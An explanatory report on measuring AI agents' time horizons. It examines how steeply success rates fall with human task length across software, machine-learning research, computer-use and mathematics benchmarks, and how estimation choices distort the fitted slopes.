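SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from large open-source projects. Its annotators sorted the tasks into four groups by how long an engineer familiar with the code would need: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. The longest group has only three tasks, so in practice the curve of success rate against task length depends on the other three groups.

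METR timed contractors on six of the tasks and found that the annotators' estimates were much too low for the easy ones. Four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean of these times is 33 minutes, but METR had assigned the group 4 minutes. Two tasks estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, as estimated.

An error of this kind changes the slope. The annotators estimated that the longer group takes about 31 times as long as the shortest (five doublings), but the contractors' times differed by a factor of about four (two doublings). Spreading the same AI results over two doublings instead of five would make the slope about two and a half times as steep. Six tasks are too few to correct the curve, but they are enough to cast doubt on a slope based on the annotators' estimates.

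The error also distorts comparisons between AIs. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. As a result, progress looked about twice as fast on SWE-bench Verified, where horizons doubled around every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's tasks.

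On issues from one of METR's own software projects, contractors who were less familiar with the code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. AIs' success rates on these issues roughly matched what METR's curves predicted from the contractors' times, but were lower than the maintainers' times would suggest. For example, a maintainer took 5 minutes to add simple comments to ten files, and a contractor took 93. AIs failed at this task in all of about 30 attempts.

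### LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench is a collection of competitive programming problems, which are short, self-contained puzzles with a definite answer. METR found that AI success rates fell much more steeply with task length on LiveCodeBench than on METR's own tasks. In both cases, the decline was similarly steep for weak and strong AIs.

METR's figures also imply a rough slope. METR assumed that hard problems are five times as long as easy ones, a gap of 2.3 doublings. To match the slope of 0.6 in its own suite, they would have to be forty times as long, a gap of 5.3 doublings. The log-odds of success therefore fall by about 0.6 × 5.3 = 3.2 from easy to hard problems, and dividing that by 2.3 doublings gives a slope of about 1.4.

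Suppose that an AI solves half of the 20-minute problems:

| Problem length | Success at slope 1.4 | Success at slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 86% | 69% |
| 20 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 40 minutes | 20% | 35% |

METR suspects that the hard problems are harder for reasons mostly unrelated to length. For instance, a problem may depend on spotting a trick, and writing more code won't help an AI that misses it.

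Assuming a slope instead of measuring it can distort horizon estimates. When METR recalculated the LiveCodeBench horizons from overall scores alone, using its standard slope of 0.6, the result greatly exaggerated the lead of o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. LiveCodeBench's curve is steep, so a small increase in the horizon produces a large increase in the score. With a slope of 0.6, the same increase in the score implies a much larger increase in the horizon.

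### SWE-Lancer

SWE-Lancer has about 1,400 freelance programming jobs from Upwork, each with the price the client paid. If price reflects hours of work, AIs should do worse on more expensive jobs. METR found no significant relationship between a job's price range and the success rate of OpenAI's o1.

The result surprised METR, because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as HCAST and SWE-bench Verified, where success does fall with task length. Thomas Kwa, lead author on METR's original paper, wrote in January 2026 that he still didn't know the reason. Part of the reason may be that prices also depend on a freelancer's hourly rate and the client's urgency, which would make price a rough measure of length and flatten the curve. But the finding covers only one model, from 2024, and can't show whether success would also be unrelated to the hours the jobs took.

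METR advises against calculating a horizon in dollars for SWE-Lancer. It recommends reporting either the plain success rate or the share of the total payment that an AI would have earned.

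## Machine learning research

AIs also succeed less often on longer tasks in machine learning research, but the decline is less regular than in software engineering. Most of the slopes implied by published results are below the 0.6 for METR's suite. All are rough, because the task lengths are mainly estimates and because, in two of the main sources, neither the estimates nor the scoring fits the success-curve method well.

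### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues chose the new, longer tasks in METR's November 20 update for their relevance to AI research and development. According to Faisal, the best AIs can now complete tasks about a working week long, and this length doubles about every 110 days. That is close to METR's earlier estimates with version 1.1 of the old suite, which were 131 days for AIs released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

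Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Errors in these estimates affect the horizons more than the doubling time, at least if the errors are similar at all task lengths. ErnestScribbler tested this on METR's older data by shifting the human times by as much as individuals typically differ from one another. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by no more than 10% in any version of the analysis.

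Errors that grow with task length would be more serious. Suppose experts estimate eight-hour tasks correctly but estimate 40 hours for tasks that take 20. An AI that seemed to progress from 8 hours to 40 would have gained only 1.3 doublings, not 2.3. A reported doubling time of 3.6 months would then really be 6.3 months.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two plots with any new or extended set of timed tasks. The first shows each task as a point, with its human time on one axis and its difficulty, estimated from the AIs' results, on the other. If the points cluster around a rising line, human time is a good guide to difficulty. If they are widely scattered or the line is level, a longer horizon is weak evidence of greater ability. The second plot shows each AI's chance of success at several fixed task lengths, so readers can see whether a longer horizon came with a real increase in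 success.

METR also added a few tasks that require judgment and that no program can score. In one, an AI designs a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers assess whether they could use it. According to Newsroom America, they found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR still rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the bar must be lower than an evaluation METR would use. In another task, AIs scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

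These results can't be placed on a success curve because there are too few tasks to compare short ones with long ones, and because a staff member's rating is not a success rate. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The 3.6-month doubling time therefore describes research work with a checkable result, such as making a training program run faster, not choosing what to research.

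### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work that the company's researchers give to AI agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of the tasks that take a person two to four hours.

Success rates varied widely by kind of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model), a gap of 2.4 in log-odds. On METR's suite, tasks must be 16 times longer to produce a gap that large. Some of the gap may reflect task length, if the coding tasks also take people longer.

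In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) used the same data to estimate the agents' 80% horizon, which gives a second point on the curve. The central estimate works out at about 12 minutes, and Faisal gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes. The middle of the two-to-four-hour range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 2 hours 50 minutes, which is 3.4 doublings longer than 16 minutes. If both results describe the same agents, the log-odds of success fall from 1.39 to −0.16 between those two lengths, a slope of about 0.45 per doubling. The slope is 0.40 if the 80% horizon is 12 minutes. With either slope, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours.

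The curve is based on only two points, but a slope of 0.40 to 0.45 is plausible for work of such mixed difficulty. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. Impossible tasks lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, an AI would need to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6 on the possible tasks, this would cut the 80% horizon by more than half but the 50% horizon by less than a quarter, making the curve look flatter.

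Naam's main argument is that the curve for the labs' internal work sits at much shorter task lengths than METR's chart would imply. For the same model, the 80% horizon implied by METR's chart is 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal work. At Google, where the internal 80% horizon is about nine minutes, the ratio is 41. Naam converted the longer horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, rather than running the models on METR's tasks, so part of the gap could come from the conversion.

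The gap also depends on the success rate chosen. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is almost nine hours. With METR's usual slope, an 80% horizon of nine hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 44 hours, which is about 20 times the two-hour horizon on OpenAI's tasks. Even a twentyfold gap suggests that METR's horizons are a poor guide to how long a task an AI company can safely hand over to AI.

### WeirdML

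WeirdML is a set of 17 unusual machine learning problems. In one of them, the AI receives 1,000 examples, each made up of 512 points on a plane. Some of the points trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The AI must write a program that learns to recognise the shapes and finishes within two minutes on a single graphics chip. The score is the share of new examples the program classifies correctly.

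*WeirdML Time Horizons* reports estimates from four AIs (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4) of how long the benchmark's tasks would take a typical AI researcher working without AI help. The benchmark's creator asked AIs because paying people to do the tasks was unaffordable. The AIs saw a full description of each task and examples of programs that had reached different scores. For each task, they separately estimated the time needed to score 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95%.

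Each task therefore counts as five tasks, one for each score. An AI whose program scores 75% passes the first three and fails the last two. The analysis pairs each pass or failure with the four time estimates and fits a logistic curve to all the pairs.

| AI | Release | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 24 minutes | 4–51 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.9 hours | 1–3.5 hours |
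| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6.2 hours | 4.2–10.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 14.5 hours | 8.6–24.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 37.7 hours | 21.6–62.4 hours |

The horizon doubled about every 4.8 months, with a 95% range of 3.8 to 5.8. The trend was steady, with no sign of the speed-up that METR found in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found no acceleration on WeirdML, but did find it on three other measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. One possible reason is that WeirdML gives AIs no external tools, and companies have not recently focused on training AIs to work without them. But only about a year of data predates the first reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a change of pace.

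#### Stricter scores, shorter horizons

The most useful result is that GPT-5 was less likely to reach a high score than a low one even when the estimated human times were equal. The creator fitted one curve to GPT-5's results for reaching 25% or 50%, another for 70%, and a third for 90% or 95%. The horizon was shorter at the stricter scores. If human time determined how hard something is for an AI, the three curves would coincide, because the extra time a person needs to reach a stricter score would already account for the extra difficulty.

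The creator's explanation is that tasks that take people the same number of hours can require very different kinds of work. A modest score on one task may require a lot of routine code, which AIs write quickly and well. A score of 95% on another may take little code but require a clever idea and some trial and error. Both might take a person ten hours, but an AI would have a much better chance on the first.

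Each group had little data, and the fits are least reliable when an AI passes nearly everything in one group and fails nearly everything in another. The raw success rates show the same pattern, though, so the fitting method can't fully explain it, but errors in the estimated times could. If the AIs underestimated how long people take to reach high scores, the stricter tasks would be longer than labeled, and GPT-5's lower success on them would be expected.

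The only human check on the AIs' time estimates came from the creator, who estimated the times for three of the tasks before looking at the AIs' answers. The creator's estimates were about three times lower than the AIs' for a score of 25% and eight times lower for 95%, so the AIs seem to overestimate the time needed, especially for high scores. When the creator adjusted all the times to match, the gap between the three curves grew. One person's guesses about three tasks are weak evidence, but they make it harder to dismiss the result as an error in the AIs' estimates.

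The adjustment also lowers the horizons by a factor of three to eight and lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months. Without the adjustment, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on WeirdML is about three times the 12 hours METR reported. With it, WeirdML's horizons are close to METR's, which the creator thinks is probably a coincidence. WeirdML and METR also assume different working conditions for people. WeirdML's imaginary researcher can search the internet and run as many experiments as time allows before submitting, but the AIs have no such tools.

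#### Why the slope is hard to read

The analysis doesn't report a slope, and the one it fits would be hard to interpret because three problems distort it.

- The four AIs' estimates for the same task sometimes differ more than tenfold. Using all four spreads each result over a wide range of lengths, which flattens the curve.
- Longer times tend to go with stricter scores. Some of the fall in success that the curve attributes to length really comes from the stricter score, which makes the curve too steep.
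- If the AIs overestimate the times for high scores most, they exaggerate the range of lengths, which flattens the curve again. Suppose they put 25% on a task at 6 hours and 95% at 96 hours, a gap of four doublings. The creator's corrections would make that 2 hours and 12 hours, a gap of 2.6 doublings, and the same results would give a slope about one and a half times as steep.

WeirdML is therefore better evidence that human time leaves out part of a task's difficulty than of how steeply success falls in machine learning.

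### MLE-bench

*MLE-bench*, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine learning model for a problem. An AI succeeds if its entry would have won at least a bronze medal against the human contestants. In the original results, the best agent, o1-preview running in a program called AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of the competitions.

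OpenAI sorted the *MLE-bench* competitions into three tiers by how long an experienced person would need to code a solution, excluding the time the model takes to train. *When Agents Train Algorithms* gives the limits as under two hours for low, two to ten hours for medium and more than ten hours for high. The *MLE-bench* repository recommends giving agents 24 hours per competition in every tier and reporting each tier's scores separately.

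Five agents have scores for every tier in Wizwand's tables dated January 2026: *Machine learning engineering on MLE-bench Low* and the matching pages for *MLE-bench Medium*, *MLE-bench Hard* and *MLE-bench (All)*. The last two columns below show the falls in log-odds between tiers.

| Agent | Low | Medium | High | Fall, low to medium | Fall, medium to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeroo | 68% | 45% | 40% | 0.97 | 0.19 |
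| R&D-Agent | 68% | 21% | 22% | 2.08 | −0.07 |
| AIRA-dojo | 55% | 22% | 22% | 1.47 | 0.02 |
| ML-Master | 48% | 20% | 24% | 1.31 | −0.25 |
| AIDE | 36% | 8% | 12% | 1.80 | −0.36 |

All five agents do much worse on the medium tier than on the low one. Performance declines almost no further from medium to high, and three of the five do slightly better.

Calculating a slope requires a typical length for each tier. Reasonable guesses are one hour, four and a half hours and 20 hours, which are each about 2.2 doublings apart. The slope from low to medium is then between 0.45 and 0.96, which is similar to METR's 0.6 or steeper. From medium to high, it is close to zero. From low to high, the five slopes average 0.33 and run from 0.25 to 0.47. If high-tier competitions typically took 40 hours instead of 20, these slopes would run from 0.20 to 0.38. The slope from medium to high is shallow for any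 choice of lengths, because success rates hardly change between those tiers.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain why all five curves level off, although the high tier has only 15 competitions and one medal there changes an agent's score by almost 7 percentage points. A likelier reason is that the tiers are based on how long it takes to code any solution, while a medal requires a better solution than most contestants found. A medal can be hard to win in a competition with simple code if thousands of people have spent weeks refining their entries, and a competition that takes days to code may have attracted weaker contestants.

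The strongest agent shows a similar drop. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark* lists Disarray, which combines several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, at 77.78% overall and 90.91% on the low tier, which implies about 72% on the medium and high tiers together. Its log-odds of success fall by 1.3 from the low tier to the other two, compared with 1.0 to 2.1 for the five older agents. Disarray wins about eight times as many medals as AIDE on the harder tiers, yet its drop is only a little smaller than AIDE's 1.7. As on METR's suite, better agents seem to raise the whole curve more than they change its steepness.

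Newer models have since overtaken Disarray's. An agent that scores 90.91% on MLE-bench's low tier misses a medal in only two of the 22 competitions, so that tier is now too easy to show much about how steeply the best AIs' success rates fall as tasks get longer.

### RE-Bench

RE-Bench, the set of research problems that METR includes in its suite, was instead designed to compare people and AIs given the same amount of time on each problem. A program scores their results, for example by how fast they made a piece of code run. The tasks have no natural end point, because fast code could nearly always be faster.

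The natural curve for such data plots score against time allowed. It rises because more time usually improves the result, whereas a success curve falls as tasks get longer. In the original 2024 results, agents gained less from extra time than human experts did. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

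If the two curves cross at eight hours, people and agents do equally well on the same problem when each has eight hours. This is different from a 50% horizon of eight hours, which means that the agent has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. The crossing point also depends on the agent's own working time, which a success curve leaves out.

METR uses an eight-hour pass mark to turn RE-Bench scores into passes and failures. This makes it possible to fit a success curve, but it discards most of the information about how results improve with time. It also gives every RE-Bench task the same length, so RE-Bench alone can't be used to measure how success changes with task length.

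As with WeirdML, a higher pass mark would make success rarer, but under METR's rule the task length would stay at eight hours. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the people METR tested on RE-Bench were allowed to use language models. If that help raised their scores, it also raised the mark that AIs have to reach, making the AIs' success rates at eight hours lower than they would have been against people working unaided.

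## Computer use and web browsing

In 2025, agents that used a computer screen or web browser had much shorter horizons than agents that wrote code. A shorter horizon means that success rates drop at shorter task lengths, but it doesn't show how steeply they fall. Evidence on steepness came in 2026, mainly from *OSWorld 2.0*, and suggests a slope close to the one for software.

### The short horizons of 2025

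The 2025 comparison used two benchmarks. OSWorld consists of short desktop tasks, usually in one or two applications, which an agent does by looking at screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard. WebArena consists of tasks on copies of everyday websites, where the agent can read the page's code as text.

METR estimated that horizons on both were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, where they ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes. Both estimates depend on the assumed slope of 0.6.

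For OSWorld, at least, the size of the gap hardly depends on that assumption. In spring 2025, Epoch AI put the best score so far at 42.5% and the median human time at about 112 seconds, which METR's adjustment for failed human attempts raises to 155. When an agent succeeds on nearly half the tasks, its horizon must be close to their typical length, whatever the slope. This no longer holds once scores are high. The table shows the horizons that two scores would imply if every task took 155 seconds:

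| Slope | Best agent in spring 2025 (42.5%) | Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026 (83.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 seconds | 3.9 hours |
| 0.6 | 109 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 1.4 | 133 seconds | 6 minutes |

The spring 2025 horizon is between one and two and a quarter minutes in every row. The 2026 horizon could be six minutes or almost four hours, so OSWorld's short tasks can no longer show how long a task the best agents can handle. (The 2026 score comes from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark.)

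METR also found that computer-use horizons were roughly two years behind those for software and were doubling about as fast. The doubling rate is less certain than the gap, because it depends more on the assumed slope. If the true slope were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the horizon would have doubled twice as often as METR calculated.

### Misplaced clicks

METR suggested poor tooling as one explanation for the short horizons. The OSWorld paper had attributed 75% of the examined failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Agents had to work out exact coordinates from a screenshot, and a click that missed a button could make them fail a task they otherwise understood. METR doubted that this explained the equally short horizon on WebArena, where agents could work from the page's code.

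Misplaced clicks can shorten the horizon without making the curve unusually steep. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance on every step of making a mistake it can't recover from. It then has an even chance of completing a 23-step task. If better clicking cuts the risk to 0.3%, it has an even chance of completing a 231-step task. Doubling either task's length lowers the chance of success to 25%, so the curve keeps its shape as it shifts to tasks ten times as long.

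Some errors, such as forgetting an instruction from the beginning, become more likely as a task goes on. These errors make the success rate fall more steeply as tasks get longer. If the risk on each step grew in proportion to the number of steps already taken, doubling the task's length would lower the chance of success from 50% to about 6%.

By 2026, clicking was no longer the main problem for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* used GPT-5.5 to label what went wrong in each agent's attempts, and people checked the labels. An attempt could have several labels.

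| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Misread or mishandled something on the screen | 20% | 46% |
| Ended with a plausible but inexact result | 85% | 84% |
| Stopped before finishing or checking the work | 83% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 has fewer problems with the screen partly because it avoids using it. In 71% of the tasks, it worked mainly through code, files or programming interfaces. To play Chrome's dinosaur game, it wrote a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. Much of the computer use in these benchmarks is therefore programming, so the success curve for computer use might look more like the one for software.

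### Has the gap closed?

The best agents now do better than ordinary users on some platforms and much worse on others. *OS-Omni*, from November 2026, has 300 tasks that take people a little over three minutes on average. The human testers had basic software skills and had not seen the tasks before.

| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 75% | 90% | 85% | 96% |
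| Web | 77% | 88% | 71% | 81% |
| Android | 73% | 77% | 81% | 67% |
| Windows | 78% | 67% | 63% | 58% |
| macOS | 80% | 50% | 54% | 40% |
| iOS | 75% | 33% | 42% | 19% |
| Desktop and phone together | 83% | 58% | 83% | 50% |

The last row covers only 12 tasks, so each task changes the success rate by more than eight percentage points. Across all 300 tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both solved about 67%, while people solved about 77%.

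Task length explains little of the difference between platforms. The benchmark's tasks were revised to reduce large differences in the number of steps people would need, and people finished the macOS tasks faster than the average task. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded twice as often on Linux as on iOS. With a slope of 0.6, tasks would have to be 11 times as long for length alone to produce a drop that large. A single time horizon for "computer use" doesn't show these differences between platforms.

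Scores on web tasks have also risen. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that WebArena scores rose from about 14% at launch to 61.7% roughly eighteen months later. People score about 78% on that benchmark. Live websites were harder for the agents of 2025. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a test on live sites, and found that most agents completed only about 30% of its tasks.

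GPT-5 had the best result on Online-Mind2Web in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), at 42.3%. It scored 32.0% when a different program connected it to the browser, so the scores depend on that program as well as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 88% on the web tasks in *OS-Omni*, but that benchmark relies heavily on purpose-built sites and applications, whereas live sites can change their layout, show different advertisements or block the agent.

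Agents have caught up with people on some short tasks, but the gap between computer-use and software horizons seems as wide as before. If *OS-Omni* has a slope of 0.6, GPT-6 Astra's score implies a horizon of about ten minutes after METR's adjustment for failed human attempts. That is about five times the best OSWorld horizon of spring 2025. Meanwhile, software horizons have grown from an hour or two to at least 12 hours, and GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish software tasks that take a person a working week.

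This comparison is rough because it combines different benchmarks and assumes a slope. The newer computer-use benchmarks also deliberately include things that are hard for agents. Still, an agent could improve a great deal at ten-minute desktop jobs without coming close to a horizon of several hours.

### How steep is the curve?

*OSWorld 2.0* allows a direct estimate, because its 108 tasks take people from under 45 minutes to six hours. In one task, the agent must claim expenses for a conference trip. It reads the reimbursement policy, finds receipts in an email inbox, checks them against bank records, looks up an employee number in an earlier claim, and fills in and submits the form.

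The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. The researchers broke down the results by task length for four other models:

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
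| 163–360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fitting a slope to these results requires assuming a typical task length for each group. If those lengths are 25, 65, 110, 150 and 240 minutes, a maximum-likelihood fit gives a slope of about 0.58 for GPT-5.5 and 0.49 for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's slope becomes 0.50 if the shortest group is set at 20 minutes, and 0.67 if it is set at 30. All of these slopes are close to the 0.6 that METR assumed.

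Comparing the old and new benchmarks gives a similar figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified and 20.6% on *OSWorld 2.0*, whose median task is about 48 times as long as the original OSWorld's. That is a fall of 2.97 in log-odds over about 5.6 doublings, or 0.53 per doubling. METR warns that combining benchmarks this way can mislead, because they differ in more than length. *OSWorld 2.0* also has stricter scoring and more complicated tasks.

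Both methods imply short horizons. The fitted curves cross 50% success at about eight minutes for GPT-5.5 and five minutes for Claude Opus 4.7, and the comparison between benchmarks gives about 15 minutes for Claude Opus 4.8. The horizons from the fitted curves are extrapolations, since all four models failed most of the tasks even in the shortest group.

GPT-5.5 completed only 15 tasks in this breakdown, so its results are compatible with slopes from about 0.1 to 1.1. The human times are coarse because two annotators gave ranges such as 10–30 minutes and the researchers used the midpoints. Random errors in those times would make the fitted curve shallower than the true one.

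Success barely falls for tasks up to about two and a quarter hours long, then drops sharply. Chance could explain part of the drop. Even if GPT-5.5's success rate had stayed at 17% on the longest tasks, it would have had about a 1 in 22 chance of failing all 17 of them. Other models also failed them all, but they attempted the same tasks, so a few unusually hard ones could have affected every model.

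The step limit doesn't explain GPT-5.5's failures on long tasks. Its score was about 14% whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps, and the annotations list running out of steps or time as a problem in only one of its 108 attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 had that problem in 26 attempts, so the limit may make its success rate fall somewhat more steeply as tasks get longer.

A curve based on partial credit would be much higher and probably flatter. A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and tasks have 27 checkpoints on average. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit but completed only a fifth of the tasks. Partial scores also stayed high on the longest tasks, none of which were completed by any of the four models in the breakdown.

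How long a task takes people is a better predictor of how much work an agent does than of whether it succeeds. Agents usually take more steps on longer tasks, but many tasks that people finish quickly are still hard for them. Of the tasks that take people under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents, meaning that five models earned less than 30% of the credit on average, and only 11% were easy, meaning that the models averaged more than 70%.

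A person closes a moving pop-up without thinking, but an agent that works from screenshots may click where the button was a few seconds ago. An obstacle like this can make a ten-minute task as hard for the agent as a two-hour one, so success rates fall less steeply as tasks get longer.

#### Long because of repetition

*OS-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on long, repetitive desktop tasks. People completed 82.6% of them, GPT-5.4 completed 11.5%, and every other agent tested completed less than 3%.

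An agent that handles each item correctly 95% of the time has only a 13% chance of getting through 40 items without a mistake, assuming the errors are independent. The overall completion rate doesn't show whether the agents failed because small errors added up in this way, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR wouldn't count a batch of unrelated items as one long task, and *OSWorld 2.0* avoids tasks whose difficulty comes from repetition. Results on repetitive tasks therefore shouldn't go on the same curve as theirs, even when the total human time is equal.

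### Success against number of actions

Some studies measure task length by counting actions instead of timing people, most simply by counting the steps agents take. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which tests agents on tasks involving many software tools, sorts tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns agents took. Success was generally lower in the groups with more turns.

Failure can itself make a run longer, because an agent that gets stuck may repeat the same action until it reaches the step limit. On the same *OSWorld 2.0* tasks, MiniMax M3 averaged 327 steps per task and completed under 5%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 95 steps and completed 13%, so the difference in steps reflects the agents. Some agents also combine several actions into one step, which makes their runs look shorter.

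*InteractiveWorld* avoids this problem by counting the actions in a reference solution. Its tasks are physical jobs, such as clearing up a laboratory or finding a lost tool, rather than computer use. An AI sees what a simulated person sees through smart glasses and tells the person how to do the job. There are 20 tasks in each of six families: guidance, planning, accessibility, decisions, preventing mistakes and finding objects.

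The researchers fitted a logistic curve for each of eight models in each family, and 45 of the 48 curves sloped downward. The average trend was negative in all six families, but not all six trends were statistically significant on their own. With all six families combined, success fell 43 points from the shortest tasks to the longest.

The researchers caution that the result doesn't prove that length causes failure. Longer tasks may also involve more searching, more objects, more changes to track, or stricter safety rules. They call the result provisional, partly because they had to reconstruct some of the data from saved records.

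Another of their experiments shows that much of the difficulty is present even without a long task. They stopped the guidance tasks just before the AI had to speak and asked it for the next useful instruction. Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly 45% of the time when it had to make only this one decision, compared with completing 20% of the full tasks.

Memory is part of the difficulty, but keeping notes did not help with every kind of task. When three models could keep running notes, their success rates at finding objects rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, but two of them did 5 points worse at planning.

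### Long histories on the web

A web agent can also fail because of what came before the task. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by lengthening an agent's history without lengthening the task. The study split ordinary web tasks into two parts, with the second depending on the first. For example, an agent might look for hotels near an airport and later have to find restaurants near "that airport".

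Between the two parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated web tasks, lengthening the agent's history to as many as 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They also moved the browser to the site from the last unrelated task, so the agent had to work out where to return.

| Model | No unrelated history | 150,000 tokens of history |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 46.2% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.4% | 2.7% |

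With the long history, the log-odds of success fell by about 1.2 for o4-mini and 3.4 for GPT-4.1. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, making a task four times as long would have about the same effect as the long history had on o4-mini. For GPT-4.1, the task would have to be almost 50 times as long. However, the long history would not increase the time needed by a person who remembered the airport.

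The agents often got stuck in loops or continued the most recent unrelated task. Having a model first summarize what mattered for the current task helped only modestly, and only for three of the four models tested.

This effect could make success rates fall more steeply as tasks get longer, because an agent deep into a long task has a long history. It may be weaker in real tasks, where much of the history is relevant. Chung and colleagues also tested only models from 2025, and o4-mini coped far better than GPT-4.1. But in 2026, agents on *OSWorld 2.0* still forgot details they had gathered hundreds of steps earlier.

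### Actions and minutes

Success rates plotted against number of actions can't be compared directly with those plotted against human time, because the two measures don't increase in proportion. *OS-Omni*'s tasks take people an average of 67.5 actions and 201 seconds, compared with 15 actions and 112 seconds for OSWorld's, so they are 4.5 times as long in actions but less than twice as long in time.

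Suppose an agent's log-odds of success were 1 lower on the task with more actions. That task is 2.2 doublings longer in actions, which gives a slope of 0.46 per doubling, but only 0.84 doublings longer in minutes, which gives a slope of 1.18. The same two results would give a shallower curve than METR's if length were measured in actions, and one about twice as steep as METR's if it were measured in minutes.

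Human time does not, in general, rise in proportion to the number of actions or to a fixed power of it. The slope can therefore differ between the two scales, and no single factor converts one slope to the other in every case. Reading a long policy document may take a person 20 minutes and a few scrolls, while filling in a form can take dozens of clicks in a minute. On *OS-Omni*, people needed more actions but less time for the macOS tasks than for the Android ones.

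The curves from *InteractiveWorld* also use a relative length scale, which runs from 0 for the shortest task in a family to 1 for the longest, whatever the actual numbers of actions. The same curve can therefore imply different slopes per doubling of task length. Suppose success falls from 60% to 17% across the scale, a drop of 2 in log-odds. The slope is 2 per doubling if the longest task has twice as many actions as the shortest, but 0.5 if it has 16 times as many.

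Counting actions is useful for studying errors that can happen at any step, such as a misplaced click, while human time is more useful for deciding which jobs to hand over to agents. To compare how steeply success falls under each measure, researchers would need both measures for every task, along with the agents' results on each one.

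## Mathematics and science questions

Exam questions have definite answers, and timed exams give a rough idea of how long people need, so the questions seem easy to place on a success curve. In METR's 2025 comparison, horizons on mathematics and science questions were about as long as those for software, but the slopes of the curves were harder to estimate. AIs have since moved on to mathematical problems for which no human completion time exists.

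### Lengths for contest problems

Mock AIME imitates the AIME, an American mathematics exam. Its 45 problems come from three practice papers written by students in an olympiad training programme, according to Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*. METR's question lengths are assumed, as described earlier. A researcher who had taken the AIME four times divided the exam time among the questions, and METR then increased the times for later questions to allow for students who fail them.

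How much to lengthen the task times depends on the assumed student's ability. METR assumed a student who scores about 10 out of 15, roughly among the top 250 in the United States, to match the ability of the people its other task lengths are based on. Assuming a stronger student would mean lengthening the times less, and the same AI results would then give a steeper slope.

METR also assigned lengths based on each question's position in the exam, where harder questions come later. A downward-sloping curve therefore shows that AIs do worse on questions that students find harder, but it is weaker evidence that working time itself matters. As in competitive programming, a question may be hard because it needs a clever idea, even if little work follows.

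MATH is an older set of competition problems in five difficulty levels. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simple app and timed himself on problems, without a calculator, until he had four examples at each level. He got 24 of 28 right. METR used his times to estimate a range of lengths for each level and raised them to account for his mistakes.

On Mock AIME, the slope was about the same for weak and strong AIs, and the horizon doubled about every three months. When METR repeated the estimate with AIME scores from other sources, the horizon seemed to grow even faster, probably because those sources didn't include models from early 2024. METR assumed the slope for MATH, so that estimate isn't evidence that success falls at the same rate in mathematics as in software.

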